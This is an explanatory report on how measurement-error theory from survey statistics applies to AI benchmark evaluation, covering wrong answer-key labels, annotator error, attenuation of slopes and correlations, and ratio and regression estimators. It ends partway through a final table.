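# Measurement error and AI benchmark scores: what errors-in-variables theory says about evaluation with noisy labels

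## Survey measurements and benchmark labels: the common problem

Measurement error is the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Survey statisticians have studied it for decades, because people misremember their incomes, round off their working hours and misread questions. Their results, known as errors-in-variables theory, describe how these errors affect averages, ratios and regression slopes. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a similar problem. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, images or tasks with stored answers, and some of those answers are wrong.

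In this report, an item is one question, image or task in a benchmark. Its recorded label is the answer the benchmark uses for scoring, whether or not that answer is correct, and the recorded labels together make up the answer key. The true label is the answer the benchmark should use.

Suppose a survey asks five people for their monthly income. They earn €2,000, €2,600, €3,100, €3,700 and €4,600, an average of €3,200. The interviewer writes down €2,100, €2,500, €3,100, €3,900 and €4,500. Four of the five figures are wrong, but the recorded average is €3,220 because the errors largely cancel.

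Now suppose the key to a ten-item multiple-choice test lists C for item 7, when the right answer is B. Three models each answer eight of the ten items correctly. The first chooses B on item 7 and scores 7, because its correct answer is marked wrong. The second chooses C and scores 9, because its wrong answer is marked correct. The third chooses D, which is correctly marked wrong, and scores 8. The models are equally accurate, but one bad label has spread their scores over 20 percentage points.

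The technical report *Jais 3* (2026), on a language model built for Arabic, cites estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets, and that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe how such errors persist because labels stay unchanged after release and later benchmarks copy them.

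### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Statisticians judge an estimate by imagining that they could repeat the whole survey many times. Bias is the gap between the average of all those estimates and the target. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance of the estimates from the target, and it combines the other two:

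MSE = variance + bias²

Each error (estimate − target) equals (estimate − average estimate) + (average estimate − target). Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term, which averages zero because the first bracket does.

A larger sample reduces the variance but does not change the bias. Caliendo, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages*, linked 59,118 wage reports from a German household survey to the same people's social security records. Respondents understated their monthly wages by €186 on average, or about 7.3%. Suppose that recorded wages have a standard deviation of €1,500. The mean of 100 reports then has a variance of 22,500 and a squared bias of 34,596. With 10,000 reports, the variance drops to 225, but the squared bias is still 34,596. Increasing the sample a hundredfold therefore reduces the typical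 error (the square root of the MSE) only from €239 to €187.

### The classical error model

The standard theory deals with two quantities for each person in the sample. The study variable, Y, is the one whose mean the statistician wants. The auxiliary variable, X, is a related quantity with a known mean, which helps to estimate the mean of Y. If Y is this year's income, X could be last year's, whose national average appears in tax records. The survey captures neither exactly. In the notation of Singh, Singh and Smarandache (2014), in *Difference-type estimators for estimation of mean in the presence of measurement error*, the recorded values are

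y = Y + u  and  x = X + v

where u and v are the errors. Statisticians call the errors classical when they meet four conditions. Wages are a good place to see what each condition demands, since official records come close to the true values. Besides the German study there is an older American one: Bound and Krueger (1989), in *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, compared survey reports of annual earnings with employers' payroll records.

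1. The errors average zero: E(u) = E(v) = 0. Individuals may overstate or understate, provided that the two balance. The German reports fail here, by €186. The American ones came close, at least among workers whose pay fell below the ceiling on the payroll records.

2. The errors are independent of the true value. A high earner must be no more likely to understate than a low earner. Caliendo and colleagues found that the lowest-paid fifth overstated their wages on average while everyone above them understated, by more as wages rose. Bound and Krueger found a correlation stronger than −0.4 between error and true earnings for men, and a very weak one for women.

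3. The errors u and v are independent of each other. If last year's reported earnings serve as the auxiliary variable, American men break this condition too: their errors in consecutive years had a correlation of 0.40, against 0.10 for women. Singh and colleagues remark that the theory can do without the condition, at the price of longer algebra.

4. The errors are independent of every other variable in the analysis. In Germany the reporting error differed between men and women. Survey wages consequently showed a gender pay gap of 10.7%, after adjustment for other characteristics, where the official records showed 7.7%.

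*Measurement error in survey data* (Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz, 2001) states the classical assumption as zero correlation, which is weaker than independence but enough for most results about means and variances. It also reviews studies that check survey answers against records, where the errors were often negatively correlated with the true values, as in the wage data above.

When the conditions do hold, the mean of the recorded values is unbiased and only its variance suffers. Sahoo and Sahoo (1999), in *A Note on the Accuracy of Some Estimation Techniques*, work out by how much. They treat a survey as two random steps, drawing the sample and then measuring the people in it. For n people the first step contributes σ_Y²/n to the variance of the mean and the second contributes σ_u²/n, where σ_Y² is the variance of the true values and σ_u² that of the errors:

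Var(ȳ) = (σ_Y² + σ_u²) / n

Singh and colleagues give an example with ten observations of consumer spending, in which σ_Y² is 1,278 and σ_u² is 36. Measurement error raises the variance of the mean from 127.8 to 131.4, an increase of less than 3%.

Errors that depend on the true value add a further term, 2cov(Y, u)/n, which can be large. Bound and Krueger put the variance of men's true log earnings in 1977 at 0.529 and the variance of the errors at 0.116. If the errors were classical, the recorded earnings would have a variance of 0.645. But the covariance was −0.104, which lowers the variance to 0.437. The recorded earnings were therefore less spread out than the true ones, even though they contained errors.

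### How a benchmark score fits the model

To score a model, an evaluator runs it on every item, extracts its answer and compares the answer with the recorded label. A match earns 1 and a mismatch 0, and the average of these marks is the observed accuracy, ã. The true accuracy, a, is the average the evaluator would get by comparing the same answers with the true labels. For each item, Y is 1 if the answer matches the true label and 0 otherwise, y is 1 if it matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise, and u is the difference, y − Y. In the ten-item test, u is 0 on nine items. On item 7 it is −1 for the model that chose B, +1 for the model that chose C and 0 for the model that chose D. The label error rate, η, is the share of items whose recorded label is wrong, and it is 0.1 in all three cases.

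An inexpensive machine judgment serves as the auxiliary variable. Careful marking by people is slow, so evaluators often use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is correct. The judge can mark a very large pool of answers, so its average verdict over the pool is known almost exactly, much as average income is known from tax records.

| Symbol | In the survey | In the benchmark |
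|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person | An item, with the model's answer to it |
| Y | True income this year | 1 if the answer matches the true label, otherwise 0 |
| y | Recorded income this year | 1 if the answer matches the recorded label, otherwise 0 |
| u = y − Y | Reporting error | Marking error due to a wrong label: −1, 0 or +1 |
| Mean of Y | Mean income | True accuracy, a |
| Mean of y | Mean recorded income | Observed accuracy, ã |
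| X | True income last year | The judge's usual verdict on the answer |
| x = X + v | Reported income last year | The judge's verdict on one particular run |
| Known mean of X | National average from tax records | Average verdict over a large pool of answers |

A lenient judge is consistent with the model, because X only has to be related to Y, not equal to it, and v covers only the variation between runs of the judge. The model fits less well for u. A correct answer can only lose a mark and a wrong one can only gain one, so u cannot be independent of Y.

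Evaluators also have to specify which accuracy they want to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Wrong labels bias estimates of both, but only estimates of generalized accuracy also have error from sampling items. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, a random sample of 1,000 items gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

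### Where label errors come from

Recorded labels often come from annotators, people who read each item and assign it a label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat this work as measurement and carry the survey model over with one change. In a survey the true value belongs to the person who answers. In annotation it belongs to the item, and the annotator is the measuring instrument. The error that annotator i makes on item j at sitting k has three parts:

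error = d_j + t_i + e_ijk

The first part, d_j, is item difficulty, which affects everyone who labels the item. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. The second, t_i, is annotator tendency, which stays with a person across items and sittings. For example, someone without medical knowledge may keep rejecting a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures. The last part, e_ijk, is a momentary lapse due to tiredness or distraction. The same person may accept on one occasion that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and reject it on another. Most labels are categories, which can't be added like numbers, so the model adds the parts on a hidden scale and converts the total into a probability of labelling the item correctly.

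Suppose m annotators each label the item r times and the benchmark's makers average the results. The variance due to tendencies is σ_t²/m and the variance due to lapses is σ_e²/(mr). Having each annotator repeat the labeling reduces only the variance due to lapses. Adding annotators also reduces the variance due to tendencies, as long as those tendencies lean in different directions. Neither changes d_j, because it enters every label with the same sign and size.

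Majority voting behaves the same way. If three annotators choose between two labels and each errs independently 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of items. If an item is so misleading that each annotator errs 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time, which is worse than a single annotator.

High agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten members of annotation teams. They argue that agreement bears on reliability (whether a second round would give the same labels) but cannot establish validity (whether the labels are correct). Asking the same annotator twice would help isolate momentary lapses, but researchers rarely report doing it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers out of more than 80,000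 in the main archive of language-processing research.

Chew and colleagues tested their decomposition on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. When the consensus label was treated as the truth, error varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between annotators (0.30) or trials (0.22), and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. But an item counted as ambiguous if the annotators accepted more than one label for it, so ambiguity and error overlap by construction. The two "trials" were also two ways of scoring a single annotation, so 0.22 is a poor guide to how much people's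 errors vary from one sitting to the next.

### Tasks without a single true label

Everything so far assumes that a true value exists. Singh and colleagues note that this varies among survey variables. Blood sugar has a definite level that is hard to measure, economic status can be observed only through proxies, and intelligence has no intrinsic definition. Benchmarks cover a similar range. An arithmetic question has a true label even if the answer key is wrong. But Land and Bikel trace some faulty labels to ambiguous items with no single defensible answer, and *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, lists reliance on contested facts and unstated assumptions among possible item faults. A model may lose marks on such items for a valid answer.

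For tasks like detecting offensive language, Chew and colleagues allow the true label to differ between annotators. They define each person's true label as a shared reading of the item plus a stable personal departure from it, and an error as a failure to express one's own view. They reanalysed VariErr using this definition, counting a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected the reasons for it. This reversed the earlier pattern. The standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items, and ambiguous items now had fewer errors. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one. The evidence is limited because there were only four annotators, and the researchers concede that some pairs may agree merely because they share a shortcut or learned from the same guidelines.

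The formulas for means and variances still work in this setting, but the evaluator has to choose what Y is. Suppose that 60% of readers find a comment offensive and a model labels it offensive. Y is 1 if the target is agreement with the majority, but it averages 0.6 if the target is agreement with a reader drawn at random. No answer to that item can average more than 0.6 on the second target, so even an ideal model would score below 100%. Chew and colleagues also suggest measuring agreement with particular communities of annotators, which would give a separate accuracy figure for each community. The majority label is enough for the first target, but the other two require the individual labels, which many annotation teams merge into one before release.

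## Why noise in a predictor shrinks slopes and correlations

Classical errors leave the mean of a survey variable unbiased, but classical error in a predictor biases the slope of a regression line, which is the average change in the outcome per unit change in the predictor. The fitted line is flatter than the true one, and collecting more data does not remove this bias. Statisticians call it attenuation. It affects AI evaluation because researchers often use benchmark scores as predictors, for example of scores on another benchmark or of how people rate a model in practice.

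### The reliability ratio

Suppose that Y depends on X along a straight line:

Y = α + βX + e

Here β is the true slope and e is the part of Y that X does not explain. The researcher has only the recorded values, x = X + v and y = Y + u. The least-squares slope is the covariance of predictor and outcome (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of the predictor:

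b = cov(x, y) / var(x)

The numerator is cov(X + v, α + βX + e + u). The constant α contributes nothing. Under the classical conditions v is unrelated to X, e and u, and u is unrelated to X, so the only surviving term is β times the variance of X, or βσ_X². The denominator is the variance of X + v, which is σ_X² + σ_v². As the sample grows, the slope therefore tends to

b → λβ, with λ = σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_v²)

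The reliability ratio, λ, is the share of the recorded variance that comes from true differences. The error v increases the recorded variance but not the variance of the true values, so λ is below 1 whenever there is any error.

If the true slope is 2, σ_X² = 1 and σ_v² = 0.25, then λ = 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the fitted slope is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Four observations are enough to show this. Both variables average zero, so the slope is the sum of the products of the two variables divided by the sum of the squared predictor values.

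| | Predictor | Outcome | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 8/4 = 2 |
| Errors of ±0.5 in the predictor | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −2, −2, 2, 2 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| Errors of ±0.5 in the outcome | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −2.5, −1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 8/4 = 2 |

Errors in the predictor spread the points horizontally, which flattens the fitted line. Errors in the outcome scatter the points vertically, which makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. The slope's sampling variance is then roughly (σ_e² + σ_u²)/(nσ_X²), which falls as n grows.

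Small errors in a predictor shrink the slope only slightly. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives the bias at several noise levels. If the errors have a tenth of the spread of the true values, the slope shrinks by 1%. It shrinks by 10% if they have a third of the spread, and by half if the spreads are equal.

Taking differences makes the shrinkage worse. In the American earnings data, Bound and Krueger put the true share of the variance at 0.82 for men and 0.92 for women. For year-to-year changes in earnings, the shares fell to 0.65 and 0.81. A person's earnings are similar in consecutive years, so subtraction removes much of the true variation and less of the error. For the same reason, the gain in score between two versions of a model is likely to be a noisier predictor than the score itself.

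### Spearman's correction for correlations

A correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables, so errors in either one shrink it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(λ_x λ_y)

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliability ratios are 0.8 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.485. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed reversing this shrinkage by dividing the observed correlation by √(λ_x λ_y). Moss (2019) still starts from this formula in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*.

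Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, give three conditions for the correction. The errors must average zero for every unit, the errors in the two variables must be independent of each other, and no repetition of the measurement may shift all the units together. The researcher also needs the reliability ratios, which usually come from measuring the same units more than once. Averaging K measurements divides the error variance by K, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

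λ_K = Kλ₁ / (1 + (K − 1)λ₁)

If a score has a reliability of 0.5 on one run, the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of four has a reliability of 0.8. The reliability used in the correction therefore has to be for the same number of runs as the scores in the correlation.

Spearman's correction is unstable when its estimated denominator may be close to zero. Li and Ni took two measures of how hard a training image is for a model, averaged each over two training runs, and correlated them within each of the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image dataset. The corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest value was about 24,000. Li and Ni proved that even if the correlation is computed on separate training runs, the corrected value has infinite mean squared error, because the estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close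 to zero.

One proposed rule is to correct a correlation only if both reliabilities differ significantly from zero, and then to divide by the upper end of their confidence ranges. In simulations with 500 units, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 87% of runs and did no better than never correcting. Studies that compare benchmarks are closer to the second case, because their units are models and they rarely include hundreds of them.

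### When the slope may not shrink

One common misperception in epidemiology, according to *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research*, is that measurement error can only weaken an association. The derivation above assumed a single predictor with classical errors, and the result can change if there are more predictors or the errors are not classical.

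**Several predictors.** Suppose that coding ability and mathematical ability each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and that success at office programming depends only on coding ability, with a slope of 1. A researcher measures mathematical ability exactly and coding ability with an error variance of 0.25, then regresses success on both scores. The estimated slopes are 0.75 for coding and 0.125 for mathematics. The noisy coding score captures only part of coding ability, so the regression attributes some of that ability's effect to the correlated mathematics score. If mathematical ability had a true slope of 0.5, the regression would overestimate it as 0.625.

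A larger sample narrows the error bars around 0.125, which makes the false slope look more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated tests of whether one psychological measure predicts something beyond what another already predicts. With large samples and moderate reliability, the rate of false findings approached 100% in some cases. The direction of the bias can also be hard to guess. In examples on cardiovascular risk, *Random measurement error* shows that random errors can weaken a slope, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the predictors relate to each other and to the outcome.

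In **Berkson error**, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value varies around the recorded one, so that X = x + v with v independent of x. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident, where researchers assign every inhabitant the island's average dose. In this case cov(x, Y) is β var(x), so the slope is β. In the four-point example, suppose the recorded values are −1, −1, 1, 1 and the true ones are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5. The outcomes are then −3, −1, 1, 3, and the fitted slope is 8/4 = 2. The error makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Something similar happens when a researcher has no scores for individual variants of a model and assigns each one its family's average, provided that average is accurate.

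**Errors that depend on the true value or the outcome.** If high values tend to have negative errors, as in the wage data, the slope shrinks less. It is multiplied by cov(X, x)/var(x), where X is the true value and x the measured one. For the American men's log earnings this factor is (0.529 − 0.104)/0.437 = 0.97, compared with 0.82 from the classical formula. But the same errors bias the slope when earnings are the outcome. If a researcher predicts the men's earnings from another variable, and the errors depend on that variable only through true earnings, the slope shrinks to 0.80 of its true value. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) studied errors that remove part of the true variation from economic statistics and also found effects opposite to those of classical errors.

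Correlated errors in the predictor and outcome can create a slope where none exists, because cov(v, u) then enters the numerator of the fitted slope. With β = 0, σ_X² = 1, error variances of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, the fitted slope is 0.15/1.25 = 0.12. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* warns that this can happen when people report both their exposure and their illness in one questionnaire. It can also happen in AI evaluation when one judge marks both tests and favours the style of certain models. Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the errors of their two difficulty measures when both came from the same training run. In their simulations, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15.

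### Benchmark scores as predictors

To find λ for a benchmark score, an evaluator needs the spread of true accuracy among the models and the variance of the errors. Choosing a finite set of items is one source of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the models have true accuracies near 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On 400 items, the standard error of a score is 2 points, so λ = 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86. On 100 items, it is 4 points, so λ = 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61. If real-world performance rises by one point per point of true accuracy, regressing it on the 100-item score will give a slope of only 0.61.

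| Items | Standard error (points) | λ if models differ by 5 points (SD) | λ if models differ by 2 points (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 164 (the coding test HumanEval) | 3.1 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The last column shows that a benchmark's reliability depends on which models are being compared. A test that separates a mixed group of models well may hardly separate the leading ones, because their true accuracies are close together. Correlations between benchmarks are also lower among the leading models, even if the relationship between the underlying abilities is the same.

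These figures treat the errors of different models as independent, which is too pessimistic when all models answer the same items. A sample with many hard questions lowers every score, and a drop common to all models moves the regression line sideways without flattening it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models' marks on an item is usually close to the variance of one model's marks. It would be twice as large if the marks were unrelated, so the correlation between two models' marks is about 0.5, and they share about half of the sampling variance. Removing that half raises λ from 0.86 to 0.93 on 400 items and from 0.61 to 0.76 on 100. Wrong labels are also common to all models, but they act differently from independent noise in scores because they tend to lower the scores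 of accurate models more than those of inaccurate ones.

Related items bring λ back down, because several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of separate questions. The simple formula ignores this. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it, so allowing for the grouping made the error variance about nine times as large.

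A model may also answer the same question differently each time, which adds error to its score. Averaging the marks for several answers per item reduces this error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that varying answers typically contributed more than twice as much standard error to the difference between two models as the choice of items did. In that case, averaging many answers would remove over 80% of the variance of the difference.

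Whether attenuation needs correcting depends on the purpose. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks to predict missing scores, with a median error of 4.6 points. For this kind of forecasting, the shrunken slope is the right one. If a model scores 10 points above average on the 100-item test, the best linear estimate of its true lead is 6.1 points, because part of a high score is usually luck. A slope fitted on 100-item scores is too small for a 400-item test, where the best estimate for the same 10-point lead would be 8.6 points. Forecasts from published scores risk this kind of mismatch because the scores come from different sources and settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can shift a score by 1 to 3 points, and a different harness (the software that runs the test) by more than 5.

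A researcher who wants to know how strongly ability itself relates to an outcome does need a correction. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026), a study of interview answers, used a language model's ratings as predictors and checked for attenuation with simulation extrapolation (SIMEX). This method adds more noise to the predictor, tracks how the slope shrinks, and extends the curve back to zero noise. In the example with a true slope of 2, the slope is 1.6 at the original error variance of 0.25, 1.33 at 0.5 and 1.14 at 0.75, and the curve through these values reaches 2 at zero. In the interview study, some predictors lost statistical significance after the correction, but relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor. The study estimated the amount of noise from agreement between raters, so the correction did not account for any errors the raters shared.

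### How much noise scores contain

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studies a common use of scores as predictors, in which developers train small models on several candidate datasets and use the results to choose the dataset for a large model. The paper defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. It defines noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over the last few checkpoints, or saved versions, of its training run, again divided by the average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the scores of a one-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points.

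Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked in the same order as large ones. Signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with that share. This fits the formula for λ, which also depends on true spread relative to error. The two ratios are not interchangeable, though, because λ compares variances and the signal measure uses only the two most extreme models. Averaging the scores of several checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised the agreement on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability that a model gives to the correct text helped much more on some tests, raising the signal-to-noise ratio on the programming test MBPP from 2.0 to 41.8.

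All checkpoints are scored on the same items with the same answer key, so this kind of noise includes neither the choice of items nor label error. Heineman and colleagues still looked for a link between this noise and wrong labels. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions contain errors, 10 were among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio. The evidence for a link is weak, since MMLU has 57 subjects and an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance.

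The evaluator's own choices add further variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied the judge, the prompt wording and the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words), and calculated how much of the variance in the average score came from each. On 141 answers from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges over particular answers for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature a negligible amount. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and all prompt effects together for 2.7%.

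The low figure for prompts depends on which prompts Messing included. A fifth MMLU prompt did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many of their replies were cut off. Messing excluded it because it did not ask for the same kind of answer as the others. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70%.

Adding items does not reduce the variation between judges. Messing simulated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The target was the average verdict over three judges and five prompts. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt did reasonably well at 100 matches, but at 2,000 they contained the target in only 78% of cases, because they had narrowed around a single judge's verdicts.

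Such effects attenuate a regression slope only if they differ between models. A judge who is equally lenient to all models shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the slope unchanged, but a harness that suits some models better than others shrinks it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Messing estimated that these model-specific harness effects have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and each model runs under one harness drawn at random, these effects alone limit λ to 25/(25 + 12.25) = 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark contains. Averaging over six harnesses would raise the limit to 0.92.

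Prompts can also favour particular models. Li and Ni found that on the science test ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no worked examples, but 16.6 points lower when it contained two. They advise against averaging this difference away as noise, because reports usually state the number of examples, and scores with different numbers of examples measure different quantities.

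## Ratio and regression estimators of a mean when both variables are noisy

Noise in a predictor X shrinks the slope of a regression of Y on X. Survey statisticians often use the regression line only to estimate the mean of Y, and a shrunken slope is an advantage there. The two standard methods are the ratio estimator and the regression estimator. Both adjust the sample mean of Y according to how far the sample mean of X lies from its known population mean.

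The ratio method is old. In 1802 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to estimate the population of France. His sample of 30 parishes had 2,037,615 inhabitants and about 71,866 baptisms a year, or one baptism for every 28.35 people. He then multiplied the number of baptisms in the whole country by 28.35. To estimate a mean in the same way, a statistician calculates

ratio estimator = ȳ · μ_X / x̄

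where ȳ and x̄ are the sample means of the recorded values and μ_X is the known population mean of X. The regression estimator makes the adjustment by addition, using the slope b of Y on X:

regression estimator = ȳ + b(μ_X − x̄)

Suppose the people in a sample report an average monthly income of €3,300 for this year (Y) and €3,150 for last year (X), while tax records put last year's national average at €3,000. The sample's average income seems to be 5% too high. The ratio estimator divides this year's average by 1.05, which gives €3,143. With a slope of 0.8, the regression estimator subtracts 0.8 times the €150 gap in last year's averages, which gives €3,180. The ratio estimator works best if Y is roughly proportional to X, whereas the regression estimator suits any straight-line relationship.

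In *Estimation of Population Mean in Sample Surveys using Auxiliary Information*, Shalabh and Dhar (2026) give typical examples of auxiliary variables, such as plot sizes for estimating a region's wheat harvest and household counts for estimating a city's electricity consumption. These figures often come from old land registers or the last census, so even a simple X like an area or a head count can contain errors.

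### Mean squared errors in large samples

The two sample means differ from their targets by e_y = ȳ − μ_Y and e_x = x̄ − μ_X, so the regression estimator differs from μ_Y by exactly e_y − b·e_x.

The ratio estimator needs an approximation. Singh and Garg (2024), in *Modified correlated measurement errors model for estimation of population mean*, use the standard one, which starts by rewriting the estimator as

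(μ_Y + e_y) / (1 + e_x/μ_X)

In a large sample e_x/μ_X is small, and when z is small, dividing by 1 + z is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − z. The ratio estimator's error is therefore about e_y − R·e_x, where R = μ_Y/μ_X. This means the ratio estimator behaves like a regression estimator with slope R, while the plain sample mean is a regression estimator with slope zero.

All three errors have the form e_y − k·e_x, so one formula covers them:

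MSE = Var(ȳ) − 2k·Cov(ȳ, x̄) + k²·Var(x̄)

If the errors are classical, Var(ȳ) is (σ_Y² + σ_u²)/n and Var(x̄) is (σ_X² + σ_v²)/n. The covariance is ρσ_Xσ_Y/n, where ρ is the correlation between the true values. Measurement errors do not enter it, because they are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Substituting k = 0, k = R and k = β, the true slope, gives these results, each to be divided by n:

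Sample mean: σ_Y² + σ_u²

Ratio estimator: σ_Y² + R²σ_X² − 2Rρσ_Xσ_Y + σ_u² + R²σ_v²

Regression estimator with slope β: σ_Y²(1 − ρ²) + σ_u² + β²σ_v²

The last line uses β = ρσ_Y/σ_X, which makes βρσ_Xσ_Y and β²σ_X² both equal to ρ²σ_Y².

The approximation leaves out a small bias in the ratio estimator, equal to about [R(σ_X² + σ_v²) − ρσ_Xσ_Y]/(nμ_X). This bias rarely matters. For the ten observations of consumer spending mentioned earlier, with income as the auxiliary variable, the bias is 0.30 and its square is 0.09, compared with an MSE of 21.8. As n grows, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, as 1/n² rather than 1/n.

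Malik and Singh (2013), in *An Improved Class Of Exponential Ratio-Type Estimator*, split the MSE for the same spending data into a part due to sampling and a part due to measurement error. These parts are 127.8 and 3.6 for the plain mean, 16.2 and 5.6 for the ratio estimator, and 9.0 and 4.9 for a version of the regression estimator. Income and spending have a correlation of 0.964 in these data, so using the known average income removes most of the sampling variation. It removes none of the measurement error in spending and adds some from income, so the share of the MSE due to measurement error rises from 3% for the plain mean to 26% for the ratio estimator and 35% for the regression estimator. Malik and Singh correctly conclude that measurement error affects the plain mean least, but the plain mean's total MSE is still six times that of the ratio estimator.

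### How noise in X changes the ranking

An adjustment with slope k improves on the plain mean if the covariance term saves more than the last term costs. For the ratio estimator (with R positive), this happens when

β/R > ½(1 + σ_v²/σ_X²)

Without noise in X, β only has to exceed half of R. If the error variance is half the true variance, β has to exceed three quarters of R. Sahoo and Sahoo derived this condition and a mirror image of it for the product estimator, ȳ·x̄/μ_X, which has a slope of −R and which statisticians use if Y tends to fall as X rises. Singh and Garg apply both estimators to American farm data in which farm size and sales have a correlation of −0.51. For a sample of 15, the MSE is 39.6 for the plain mean, 64.3 for the ratio estimator and 29.9 for the product estimator. Neither estimator improves on the plain mean for slopes between the two conditions, and noise in X widens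 this range.

The variance of the errors in Y, σ_u², does not appear in the condition because it adds the same amount to every estimator's MSE. Only noise in X can therefore reverse the order of preference between the estimators. Singh and Karpe (2009), in *On the Estimation of Ratio and Product of Two Population Means*, credit this observation to a 1997 paper by Shalabh on the ratio method. Sahoo and Sahoo extended the finding to the regression estimator.

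For a regression estimator with slope β, the condition for beating the plain mean simplifies to σ_v² < σ_X². If the errors in X vary more than its true values, the adjustment makes the estimate worse, however strongly the true values of X and Y are related. Shalabh and Dhar show that the same limit applies to the ratio estimator when X and Y have equal spreads relative to their means. In that case β/R equals ρ, which cannot exceed 1, but the right-hand side of the ratio estimator's condition exceeds 1 whenever σ_v² > σ_X².

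### A fixed slope and a fitted slope

Sahoo and Sahoo define b as the slope in the sample, but their limit of σ_v² = σ_X² applies only if b is the error-free slope, β. In large samples, a slope fitted to noisy data tends instead to λβ, where λ is the reliability ratio of X. Putting k = λβ into the general formula gives

n × MSE = σ_Y²(1 − λρ²) + σ_u²

Since λρ² is never negative, this can't exceed the plain mean's σ_Y² + σ_u². The regression estimator with a fitted slope is therefore never worse than the plain mean in large samples, however noisy X is. Singh and colleagues reach the same expression by finding the constant k that minimizes the MSE. Shalabh and Dhar obtain it for outdated auxiliary data and conclude that the regression method keeps its advantage over the plain mean whether or not the data are current.

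The table shows n × MSE for σ_Y = σ_X = 10, ρ = 0.8, R = 1 and σ_u² = 25. The true slope is then 0.8.

| σ_v² | λ | Sample mean | Ratio | Regression, slope fixed at 0.8 | Regression, fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
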